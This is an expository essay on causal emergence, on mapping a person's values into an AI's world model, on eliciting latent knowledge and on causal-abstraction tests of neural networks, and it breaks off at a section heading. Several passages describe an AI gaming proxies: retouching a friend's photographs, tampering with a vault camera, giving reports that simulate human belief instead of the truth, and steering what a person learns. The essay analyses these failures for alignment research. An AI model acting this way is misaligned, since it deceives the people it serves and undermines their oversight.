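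If we merge the first three states into a macro-state A and call the fourth B, A always leads to A and B to B. When the experimenter sets A half the time and B half the time, the next macro-state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the intervention removes all of it. EI is therefore 1 bit, up from 0.81 in the fine-grained model, even though the coarse model contains less detail.

Hoel explains the gain by splitting EI into two factors. The size factor, log₂ n, falls from 2 to 1 because the coarse model has fewer states. The other factor, effectiveness, is higher when causes have predictable effects and different causes have different effects. It rises from about 0.41 to 1, which more than offsets the smaller size factor. The gain is greater in larger systems of this kind. With seven wandering states and one fixed state, the micro-level EI is about 0.54 bits, and it approaches zero as the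 number of wandering states grows, while the two-state model always has 1 bit.

If EI measures causal power, the macro-level has more of it than the micro-level, which reverses the exclusion argument. Hoel told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that the description of people as agents is "really real".

### Two different experiments

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the gain is only "a normalization issue". The micro-level calculation gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4, while the macro-level calculation gives A and B 1/2 each. An intervention on a macro-state usually spreads its probability evenly over the micro-states in its group, a rule that *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) states formally. The macro-level calculation therefore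 gives the four micro-states probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2.

With those weights, the next state has an entropy of about 1.79 bits. Knowing the intervention reduces this to ½ × 1.58, or about 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the micro-level model does as well as the macro-level one. The models also tie if both use the micro-level weights, which give A a probability of ¾ and B a probability of ¼. Each then carries 0.81 bits. The macro-level model's gain therefore came from using different intervention weights for the two models.

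Aaronson adds that when the weights match, the micro-level can never do worse at prediction, because anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state. He still accepts high-level causes. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and he sees no conflict between that explanation and the physics of the particles in his nose.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that matching the weights leads to absurd results. If every microscopic arrangement counts equally, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb requires counting the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down". Suppose "up" had 999 arrangements and "down" had one. Interventions drawn evenly from these arrangements would almost always set the switch to "up", so they would carry only about 0.011 bits about the bulb, even though the switch controls it perfectly. A sensible experimenter would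 try both positions equally often.

This is a good reason to use equal weights when studying the switch, but it does not justify the comparison, because one can also match the weights from the top down, as the weights of 1/6 and 1/2 do. Hoel objects that this treats the micro-level as if it were a macro-level. Yet the interventions are physically the same, and recording them in more detail cannot lose information about what happens next. Hoel also acknowledges that nobody has proved that EI is the uniquely correct measure of causation, and he considers this a better objection than Aaronson's.

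Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Intervening on a macro-state also means intervening on the micro-states that make it up, so a new causal power at the macro-level should come with some change at the micro-level, but only the description has changed. Dewhurst therefore thinks EI measures how well a description explains and predicts, which is still valuable. He compares causally emergent variables to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, which are real regularities that a coarse description captures more efficiently than a list of every detail.

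### Merging the healthy with the ill

Frederick Eberhardt, who helped develop causal feature learning, has a different objection. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) show that Hoel's theory can produce macro-variables with seriously ambiguous effects. Maximising EI sometimes merges states that have quite different effects, and averaging evenly over the states in each group then hides the difference.

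A small model of a person shows how this could matter for values. Each week the person is healthy, ill or dead. A person who is healthy or ill stays that way with probability 0.7 and otherwise switches to the other of those two states. The dead stay dead, and nobody dies unless an intervention kills them. With all three states separate, EI is about 0.997 bits. If we merge "healthy" and "ill" into "alive", it is exactly 1 bit. A theory that picks the scale with the highest EI therefore keeps the difference between life and death but discards the difference between health and illness.

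The result is also fragile. If we raise both 0.7 probabilities to 0.71, the three-state model has about 1.006 bits and scores higher. Nothing a patient cares about depends on whether illness persists with probability 0.70 or 0.71.

In their other objection, Eberhardt and Lee show that Hoel's theory often gives different results for two procedures that they argue should agree. One is to find the best coarse model for a single step and run it for two steps. The other is to work out what the detailed system does over two steps and then find the best coarse model. Suppose that health and illness each persist with probability 0.8 from one week to the next. Over one week, the three-state model has about 1.10 bits, so the theory keeps the two states separate. Over two weeks, each persists with probability 0.68 and the three-state model has about 0.98 bits, so the theory merges them. Whether the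 distinction between health and illness counts as causally emergent would then depend on the length of the time step.

### The 2025 revision

Hoel has since replaced EI. In *Now published*, a post announcing the new theory, he writes that the original had "holes and flaws" and that its measure of causation was one reason some people were unconvinced. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) bases the new version on sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient if it reliably brings about its effect and necessary if the effect would not occur without it. In the information-based form of the theory, each scale's score is its effectiveness, which is EI without the size factor and ranges from 0 to 1.

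In the four-state system, the micro-level scores about 0.41 and the merged model scores 1. The theory now assigns 0.41 to the micro-level and the further 0.59 gained by merging to the macro-level, rather than selecting one level as the best. In the model of the person, the three-state description would keep its score of about 0.63 and "alive or dead" would add 0.37, so the analysis would still include the difference between health and illness. This answers part of Eberhardt and Lee's complaint, although merging the healthy with the ill still counts as a gain under the theory.

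Hoel still recommends equal weights at each scale, but says that causal emergence no longer requires them. He finds gains even when the macro-level weights are the ones the micro-level weights imply. In the four-state system, for example, weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 give 1 bit at both levels. The score divides this information by log₂ n, the most that n states can carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The micro level therefore scores 0.5 and the macro level scores 1.

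Another of Hoel's examples has eight states in two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. When each group is merged into a single state, EI stays at 1 bit but the new score rises from ⅓ to 1. Hoel counts this as a case of emergence that the old measure missed. Aaronson's objection also predicts the unchanged EI, because the groups are the same size and so equal weights at one level imply equal weights at the other.

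So the revised score measures how much of a model's detail makes a difference to what happens next, and this measure survives Aaronson's objection. It is similar to Yablo's idea of proportionality, and a modeller could use it to find a compact description. But a model can leave out irrelevant detail without describing any additional causal power, so Dewhurst's objection still applies.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from one chosen sequence of groupings to all possible groupings. A system with just eight states has 4,140 of them. In a five-state example with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sinks, only five of the 52 groupings contribute anything. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most, as one would hope. However, the paper covers only small systems with known transition probabilities, which nobody has for a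 human body.

### From causal strength to value

If the revised theory is right, some macro-variables contribute causal power of their own. One might then argue that people's values belong with these causally emergent variables, because values should attach to what is real and the real things at each scale are those with causal power.

The best support for this argument comes from control. In the four-state system, an agent can put the system into group A and be certain it will still be there after the next step. If the agent instead wants the system to be in state 2 after that step, it can succeed with probability at most one third. Goals about stable macro-variables are easier to achieve, and an agent can plan further ahead with them. Stable effects can also be evidence of what people mean by a word, as in the barometer case.

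However, a goal that is easier to achieve is not necessarily more valuable. Suppose state 2 is worth 10, the fixed fourth state is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. Starting in group A gives an expected utility of about 3.3 after one step, while the fourth state gives 1 for certain, so the agent should choose group A. If it moved its values to the level at which its control is perfect, it would have no reason to make that choice, because A and B do not distinguish state 2 from states 1 and 3.

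Something can also matter without having strong effects. A patient may be certain to die tonight whatever anyone does, but could spend the day in comfort or in pain. In a model with one step per day and the states "comfortable", "in pain" and "dead", every state leads to "dead". EI and the new score are both zero, because no state makes any difference to the next. Yet it matters a great deal whether the patient is comfortable or in pain. A defender of the argument could get a score above zero by using one-hour steps, since pain at noon makes pain at one o'clock more likely. But the pain would be just as bad if it lasted only one step, and how bad it is does not depend on the step length the modeller chose.

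The argument would also make values depend on facts about physics that seem irrelevant to them. Hoel notes that causal emergence vanishes if the micro-level is deterministic and reversible, meaning that every micro-state leads to exactly one successor and no two share a successor, because the micro-level then already has the highest possible score. He thinks that this could hold only for a closed model of the entire universe, and that scientific models are nearly always noisier. He may be right, but people would have no reason to stop caring about their friends if the noise turned out to reflect only physicists' ignorance.

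An agent also doesn't need causal emergence to protect its values from the exclusion argument. The pulled-back utility requires only that τ map each low-level state to a high-level one. If the positions and velocities of the molecules determine whether a room is warm, then the room really is warm or cold, and an agent can prefer one to the other even if "warmth" is just a name for what the molecules are doing. Kim's argument is about what causes the thermometer to rise, and there can be a fact about the temperature even if that argument succeeds.

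The link between causal strength and value is more plausible for values that are about causes. Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom and autonomy require the psychological scale to contribute significantly to the workings of the brain and body, and they worry that brain implants could undermine this. Hoel proposes that free will requires psychological states to be the dominant contributors. If an implant moved a person's limbs regardless of what they wanted, that person would have lost something important, and the loss would be a change in what causes their behaviour.

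Even here, a higher score would not always mean more of what people value. A man with a severe compulsion may wash his hands whenever he feels the urge and at no other time. His urge is both necessary and sufficient for the washing, so it is as strong as a psychological cause can be. Someone who feels the same urge but sometimes decides to resist it has a weaker link between urge and action, but more control over their life.

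## A person's world model as an abstraction of an AI's model

The previous sections considered a single agent moving from its own coarse model to its own fine one. When an AI works for a person, the preferences are about variables in the person's model, but the AI plans with a different model that predicts better. The AI needs to identify which states in its own model count as good in the person's terms.

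### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, he ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If they include news photographs of mass graves, he ranks it low, but the AI may conclude that he objects only to genocides that reach the news.

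The AI should pursue what a person values, not the person's estimate of it, but Wentworth argues that it is hard to say what this means. A person's values depend on hidden variables, such as other people's happiness, which the person infers from what they see and hear. The person will never estimate some of these variables, such as the happiness of people they will never meet. Other variables may not correspond to anything real, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly, but if it plans with its own model, the person's utility function may be undefined.

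Watching people's choices does not solve the problem. Suppose Maria has a friend, Ana, who has moved abroad. Maria assigns a utility of 1 to Ana being happy and 0 to her being unhappy, but sees her only in photographs. Maria thinks Ana is happy with probability 0.9 if she is smiling in the photograph and 0.2 if she isn't. Maria then makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care about Ana but values a smiling photograph at 0.9 and any other at 0.2. Wentworth shows that, in general, averaging a utility function over the hidden variables, given what the person observes and does, produces a function of observations and actions that leads to the same choices. But an AI that adopted this function could satisfy it by secretly retouching Ana's photographs.

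Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* cites Stuart Armstrong's result that even a simple explanation of someone's behaviour can get their utility function exactly backwards.

### Searching for an abstraction map

One way to relate the two models is to treat the AI's as the low-level model and the person's as the high-level one, and look for a map τ that makes the person's model a causal abstraction of the AI's. The AI can then use the pulled-back utility U(τ(w)), where U is the person's utility function and w is the state of the world. The map τ describes w in the person's terms, but the utility depends on w itself, not on what the person believes about it.

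This formulation combines earlier definitions, but a review posted under Wentworth's essay proposes something close to it. The reviewer gives each hypothesis about the world a map into the person's basic model, requires the two ways of making a prediction to agree, and notes the similarity to de Blanc's work.

In Maria's case, one candidate map uses Ana's actual state of mind to determine whether "Ana is happy" is true, and another uses what a viewer would conclude from her photographs. Maria believes that happiness makes Ana sleep well and that retouching a photograph does not. If the AI retouches a photograph to make Ana look happy, "Ana is happy" becomes true under the photograph-based map, and Maria's model wrongly predicts that Ana will sleep well. This error doesn't occur under the map based on Ana's state of mind, because retouching a photograph doesn't change how she feels.

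Before the AI can search for a map, it needs the person's model, including its equations, but people don't have complete models they could write down. Wentworth compares a person's model to a computer program that represents an infinite list by storing a rule and calculating entries only as needed. The map must therefore cover variables the person has never considered, such as the happiness of a particular stranger in Mumbai.

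Someone also has to choose the allowed interventions. If they include only Maria's own actions, the photograph-based map may pass. If they include everything the AI can do, some may have no counterpart in her model, just as a premodern person's model had no place for genetic engineering. A compromise would be to require a match only for actions whose results she can describe, and have the AI consult her before taking any other action.

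The map will rarely be exact, so the AI also needs a tolerance for error, using a measure that gives weight to what the person values. Finally, it needs a rule for variables in the person's model, such as ghosts, that have no counterpart in its own.

### When the person's model is partly false

Suppose a farmer believes that offerings make his grandmother's ghost happy. He thinks the harvest succeeds with probability 0.8 if she is happy and 0.3 if she is not, and he values her happiness for its own sake. The AI's model has no ghosts. In it, half of the fields are fertile, the harvest succeeds with probability 0.8 on fertile fields and 0.3 on the others, and offerings have no effect.

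If the AI interprets "the ghost is happy" as "the farmer has left offerings", the farmer's model predicts success rates of 0.8 with offerings and 0.3 without, although the true rate is 0.55 either way. If the AI instead interprets it as "the field is fertile", the model predicts the harvest correctly but wrongly implies that offerings make fields fertile. The AI would leave offerings under the first interpretation and spread fertiliser under the second. No interpretation makes all of the farmer's equations right, because together they imply that offerings affect the harvest.

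A corrected model with only offerings and the harvest fits perfectly, but it omits the variable he values. Here too, an AI that only minimised error would lose the preference it was supposed to serve.

Wentworth would want the search to report an error in such cases instead of returning a wrong answer, and he expects such cases to be fairly rare. A commenter on his essay suggests doing whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real. For the farmer, this would mean leaving offerings, which he would at least recognise as help.

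A person's model can be false without being superstitious. Demski uses the example of depression, which people commonly treat as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. He says many psychologists instead regard it as a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. Suppose the psychologists are right and the AI's model contains the symptoms and the links between them, but no variable for depression. In the common view, a sleeping pill improves sleep without improving mood, because poor sleep and low mood are both effects of depression, whereas in the AI's model, better sleep also improves mood. Both models already contain sleep and mood, so no definition of "depression" can remove this disagreement.

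Yet someone who wants to cure depression has a sensible goal, and the AI's better model should help. Demski warns against convincing people that depression has been cured and against falling back on the flawed model. A rough map that measured depression by the number and severity of symptoms would probably be good enough here, although the same prediction error might be unacceptable for another variable.

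### Two people with identical equations

An exact map may still attach the person's preferences to the wrong thing. Suppose Maria's model also includes Eva, a stranger who lives in Ana's town. Each woman is happy with probability 0.9 if she has a job and 0.4 if she does not, and Maria's utility is 1 if Ana is happy and 0 otherwise. The AI can find a job for one of them. With the intended map, it helps Ana, and Maria's expected utility is 0.9. If the map swaps the two women, every equation still holds, but the AI finds Eva a job and leaves Ana with a 0.4 probability of being happy.

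More generally, let π be a relabelling of high-level states and interventions that leaves the person's model unchanged. If τ and ω form an exact transformation, so do π∘τ and π∘ω. The pulled-back utilities are U(τ(w)) and U(π(τ(w))), which agree in every state only if the relabelling also leaves the utility function unchanged. Maria's utility function distinguishes between the women, so relabelling them changes it.

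The 2Kα limit on lost utility does not protect Maria. Both maps have zero error, so the limit is zero for both. But it applies to loss as measured by the pulled-back utility of whichever map the AI uses, and Maria's actual loss is 0.5.

Adding the photographs to the model breaks the symmetry, because finding Ana a job changes her photographs and finding Eva a job does not. The AI can therefore use the photographs to tell which woman Maria cares about, even though they are an unreliable measure of that woman's happiness. De Blanc's requirement that two models predict the same sensor readings has a similar effect.

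Small differences may not be enough to rule out the swapped map if the AI accepts approximate maps. Suppose the photographs are missing and Eva's chance of happiness with a job is 0.88 instead of 0.9. The swapped map has an error of 0.02, so an AI with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept it. A tolerance below 0.02 would exclude the swapped map but could also exclude the intended one if Maria's beliefs about Ana were slightly wrong.

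### A model that keeps changing

Even a good map can go out of date because people learn. Demski describes someone who justifies nearly all their values, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. After learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the values without the justification. They might abandon every value they justified this way and keep only values such as physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might keep some of the values and decide that the belief in ghosts had distorted the rest.

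Demski adds that the person may not trust their own reaction in advance. An AI could predict that reaction perfectly and still not know which reaction the person would endorse after careful thought.

An AI that always used the person's latest model would also have a reason to influence what they learned. Persuading Maria that smiling photographs are what matters might be easier than making Ana happy. Fixing the model at today's version would remove this incentive, but the AI would keep acting on beliefs that Maria had given up.

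The review of Wentworth's essay suggests treating the person as a learner whose basic model leaves much of the world's behaviour unspecified. Different detailed hypotheses can fit the same basic categories, and the utility function applies to all of them. This covers a person who learns new facts about friends or harvests. It helps less when a person abandons one of the basic categories, because the basic model itself does not change.

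### Natural latents

Some variables may be easier to translate than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
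- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about a distant one.

The main theorem assumes that Bob's hidden variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of his, no matter which mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

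Suppose W records whether a building is warm or cold, a and b are unrelated details of two rooms, and separate coin tosses decide all three. Let X₁ = (W, a) and X₂ = (W, b). If Alice uses W, she has a natural latent. Bob can use W or something more detailed, such as (W, a), but he can't leave out W, because the rooms' shared warmth would be unexplained. So anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out W. If Alice used (W, a) instead, she would lose this guarantee, because Bob could use W alone, which gives no information about a.

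This also shows why redundancy is necessary in general. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He can also use X₂. Alice's variable must be a function of his in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her variable.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. All values of the coin's bias are equally likely beforehand. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

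If Alice is a person and Bob an AI, the theorem implies that part of the map τ exists. Whenever the person's variable is a natural latent, the AI's hidden variables determine it. Shared observations can prevent some swaps, for instance by linking Ana's happiness to her photographs and letters. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

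The assumptions exclude many difficult cases. The agents must agree about the probabilities, whereas the farmer and the AI disagree about offerings and harvests. They must also divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and a valued variable may not be redundant. For example, if Ana hides her grief from everyone, there may be no second part of the world from which anyone could infer it.

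The conditions for a natural latent also concern probabilities, not interventions. Before ventilators, a person's heartbeat and brain function each showed whether the person was alive, so "alive" was a natural latent over the two. Once a ventilator can keep a heart beating without brain function, the AI can't learn from any natural latent whether people valued the heartbeat or the brain function.

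A looser kind of natural latent requires only that once we know X₁, X₂ adds nothing about Λ, and vice versa. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates this with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, then once we have seen one, the other adds almost nothing about the temperature, though neither reveals it exactly. The post claimed to prove that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, so does one that meets the stricter conditions with a comparable error. In this example, the stricter latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. One step of the proof later turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

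*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation. Like the work on natural latents, the theory is meant to explain when it makes sense to add a hidden variable to a model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a suitable map exists, training an AI to use it may be difficult. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. But some sequences let a robber take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. The predictor must represent this tampering in some way, since it correctly forecasts the false picture.

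Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator would find the diamond among these points and convert its position into the person's terms, as τ should. A human simulator, like the map that determines Ana's happiness from her photographs, would instead work out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

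Both reporters, the translator and the human simulator, answer correctly whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases favours neither. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would favour the translator, but for each one they find a way the simulator might avoid it.

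| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain the person's whole model | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Looking through a very large predictor could take longer than simulating a person |
| Using variables computed late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | A robber may tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled first |
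| Working with many predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video.

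Causal abstraction suggests a different test. Suppose that removing the diamond in plain view corresponds to do(diamond = gone) in the person's model. Removing it and also falsifying the camera's picture makes the same low-level changes plus another, so an order-preserving ω must map this combined intervention to one that also sets the diamond to "gone". A human simulator outputs that the diamond is present, so it fails. The test does not require a person to recognise the tampering from the video, but someone must know which of the predictor's internal variables represent the diamond and the camera. Finding those variables may be as hard as finding the translator.

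Later work, such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), looks for patterns in an AI's internal activity that point to the truth even when its output is false.

### Using the person's own standards

In a reply to Wentworth, Demski argues that a map between models should not be imposed on a person from outside, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch between models. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, someone who doubts this will not want it to act on that belief, even if it has their utility function exactly right. If they trust the AI's methods, then by their own standards they should accept its conclusions, so the AI loses nothing by following those standards.

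Demski means that an AI should use the beliefs, and the ways of revising them, that people would endorse on reflection, not that it should copy every human error. In his later discussion of depression, he says that the AI's estimates should track the real condition according to the person's own model. The AI should not aim to match the person's estimates, because it could do that by deceiving them. People can also believe that someone else, such as an expert psychiatrist, judges a variable better than they do.

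Suppose Maria thinks the AI can tell whether Ana is depressed with 95% accuracy, while she herself is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83.

By her own standards, Maria should therefore usually accept the AI's judgement over hers. She can do so without understanding how its model represents depression, as long as she has good reason to believe the 95% figure.

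This approach handles the farmer's case better than searching for the best fit does. He might decide that he wanted to honour his grandmother's memory, and neither the soil nor the success of the harvest would determine what counts as honouring it. The approach also gives the AI a reason not to choose between Ana and Eva by causal fit alone, since Maria would reject a map that confused them.

Wentworth disagrees with Demski's suggestion that there is probably no general way to find correspondences between models. He expects one to work in most practical cases, but he agrees that the best solution would also need an account of how people should revise their concepts. The proposals could be combined by using a mathematical search to find candidate maps and the person's standards to choose among them.

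However, the AI would have to learn those standards from people's behaviour and answers, which leave much about the standards undetermined. The believer in ancestral ghosts does not yet know which revision to endorse, and different ways of helping them think about it might lead them to different conclusions. An AI that chose how they reflect could therefore influence their conclusion without giving them a false belief.

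## Testing whether a neural network implements a coarse causal model

An AI that contained a variable for "Ana is happy" or "the diamond is in the vault" would be easier to direct, but someone would first have to find and check the variable. Researchers have used causal abstraction to build such a test for neural networks. They treat the network as the low-level model and a short, readable algorithm as the high-level model, then check whether the two respond to interventions in the same way.

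### A network as a causal model

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each artificial neuron holds a number, called its activation, which a fixed formula computes from the activations in the previous layer. Each neuron is therefore a micro-variable with its own equation. A researcher intervenes by overwriting some activations partway through the calculation and letting the later layers continue from the new values. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every micro-variable of a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

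The high-level model is a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. How people use the network already determines how its inputs and outputs correspond to the algorithm's. The researcher must find the rest of the abstraction map, which links the algorithm's intermediate variables to activations inside the network.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesised algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons, L, holds S. The test has four steps:

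1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. In the algorithm, the swap changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves z at 3, so the output should be 12.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Because the new activations come from a real run, the researcher doesn't need to know which pattern of activations stands for 9. If the network still outputs 6, L probably doesn't hold S. If it outputs 15, L carries information about all three numbers.

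An output of 12 fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a network that added y and z first and stored that sum at L would also output 12 after the swap (1 + 11). Using (4, 5, 7) as the source input separates the two, since the original hypothesis predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 13. The hypothesis requires a match on every ordered pair of inputs, and the 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs.

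An older method, probing, trains a small model to predict a variable such as x + y from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds, and Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network in which this happens. An interchange intervention is meant to avoid this problem by changing the activations and observing what the network does.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of tested swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Like the average abstraction error, IIA can hide rare failures. It also needs a baseline, because in a yes-or-no task where half the swaps should change the answer, overwriting neurons that don't affect the output would still give an IIA of about 50%.

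The 2021 paper applied the test to networks that judge how two sentences are related, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The hypothesised algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT answered 88% of new examples correctly and partly matched this algorithm. A simpler network answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

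### Searching for a rotated variable

In these early tests, researchers assumed that each high-level variable had its own set of neurons, and they had to try the candidate sets one at a time. This assumption fails in the earlier example of two neurons whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees, where the network outputs 1 if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher copies the first neuron's activation from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1). The first input is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 1, but the sum falls from 1.88 to 1.54 and the network outputs 0. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees and then copies the first rotated coordinate, nothing changes, as the algorithm requires.

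*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each high-level variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, DAS rotates the activations from both runs, copies the assigned coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the network more likely to produce the output that the high-level algorithm predicts, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The network itself stays fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca, with a version that also learns how many coordinates each variable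 needs.

In one of the original experiments, a fine-tuned language model was given two sentences that differed in a single word and classified whether the first made the second true. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 100%, but these could be split into one part that represented the first word and another that represented the second. So the coordinates encoded the two words, not whether one entails the other. Swaps alone could not show this, because copying both words also copies the relation between them.

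The result was different for a small network that received four items and judged whether "the first two are equal" had the same truth value as "the last two are equal". DAS again reached 100%, but the coordinates for each comparison could not be split into representations of the items, because the network had computed the comparison and kept only the result.

### When the map does the work

A rotation can only turn the axes of the activation space, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires such a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

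- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
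- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

The adding network shows roughly how the proof works. A swap combines part of the run on (4, 5, 6) with the rest of the run on (1, 2, 3), and this combination may never occur in an ordinary run. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore translate the combination back into any activations that make the network output 12. It can do the same for every other pair of runs, because the activations identify the inputs they came from. The algorithm then matches the network perfectly even if the network never computes x + y, because the map does the addition.

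Experiments show that training can often find the kind of map that the theorem proves to exist. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. However, for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with every map they used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

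The experiments also covered Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete passages such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for whether the two names appear in the same order in both sentences. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models violate its fifth assumption.

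### Simpler maps, new inputs and theories of encoding

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout. But a linear map can find a variable only if the network encodes it linearly, and several studies suggest that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, for example, and numbers arranged along a helix. A researcher who uses only linear maps could therefore conclude that a variable is absent when the network encodes it nonlinearly.

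Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test passages were new but could contain names that had been used to find the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested only on new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the trained model has something the untrained one lacks.

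But the new inputs have to differ in the right way. On the equality task, the researchers drew the test inputs at random from a continuous range, so they almost certainly differed from the training inputs, yet the untrained network still scored over 80%. New examples of a familiar kind did not expose that map. A researcher needs some idea of what the map might have memorised, such as names, to choose a test that would.

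Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an account of how networks encode information to determine which maps to allow. Nobody has a complete account, but in the meantime researchers can report how the IIA changes as the map becomes more complex. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler nonlinear maps succeeded only later in training, so the simplest map that works provides some information. But researchers have not agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, a question that those who used probes also debated without settling.

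*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learned maps. Its method simplifies a network by removing some of its activations, and the abstraction map reads off the ones that remain. Because this map isn't learned, it can't introduce an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. The disadvantage for studying values is that the macro-variables are whichever activations remain, and these may not correspond to anything a person cares about.

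### Parasite features

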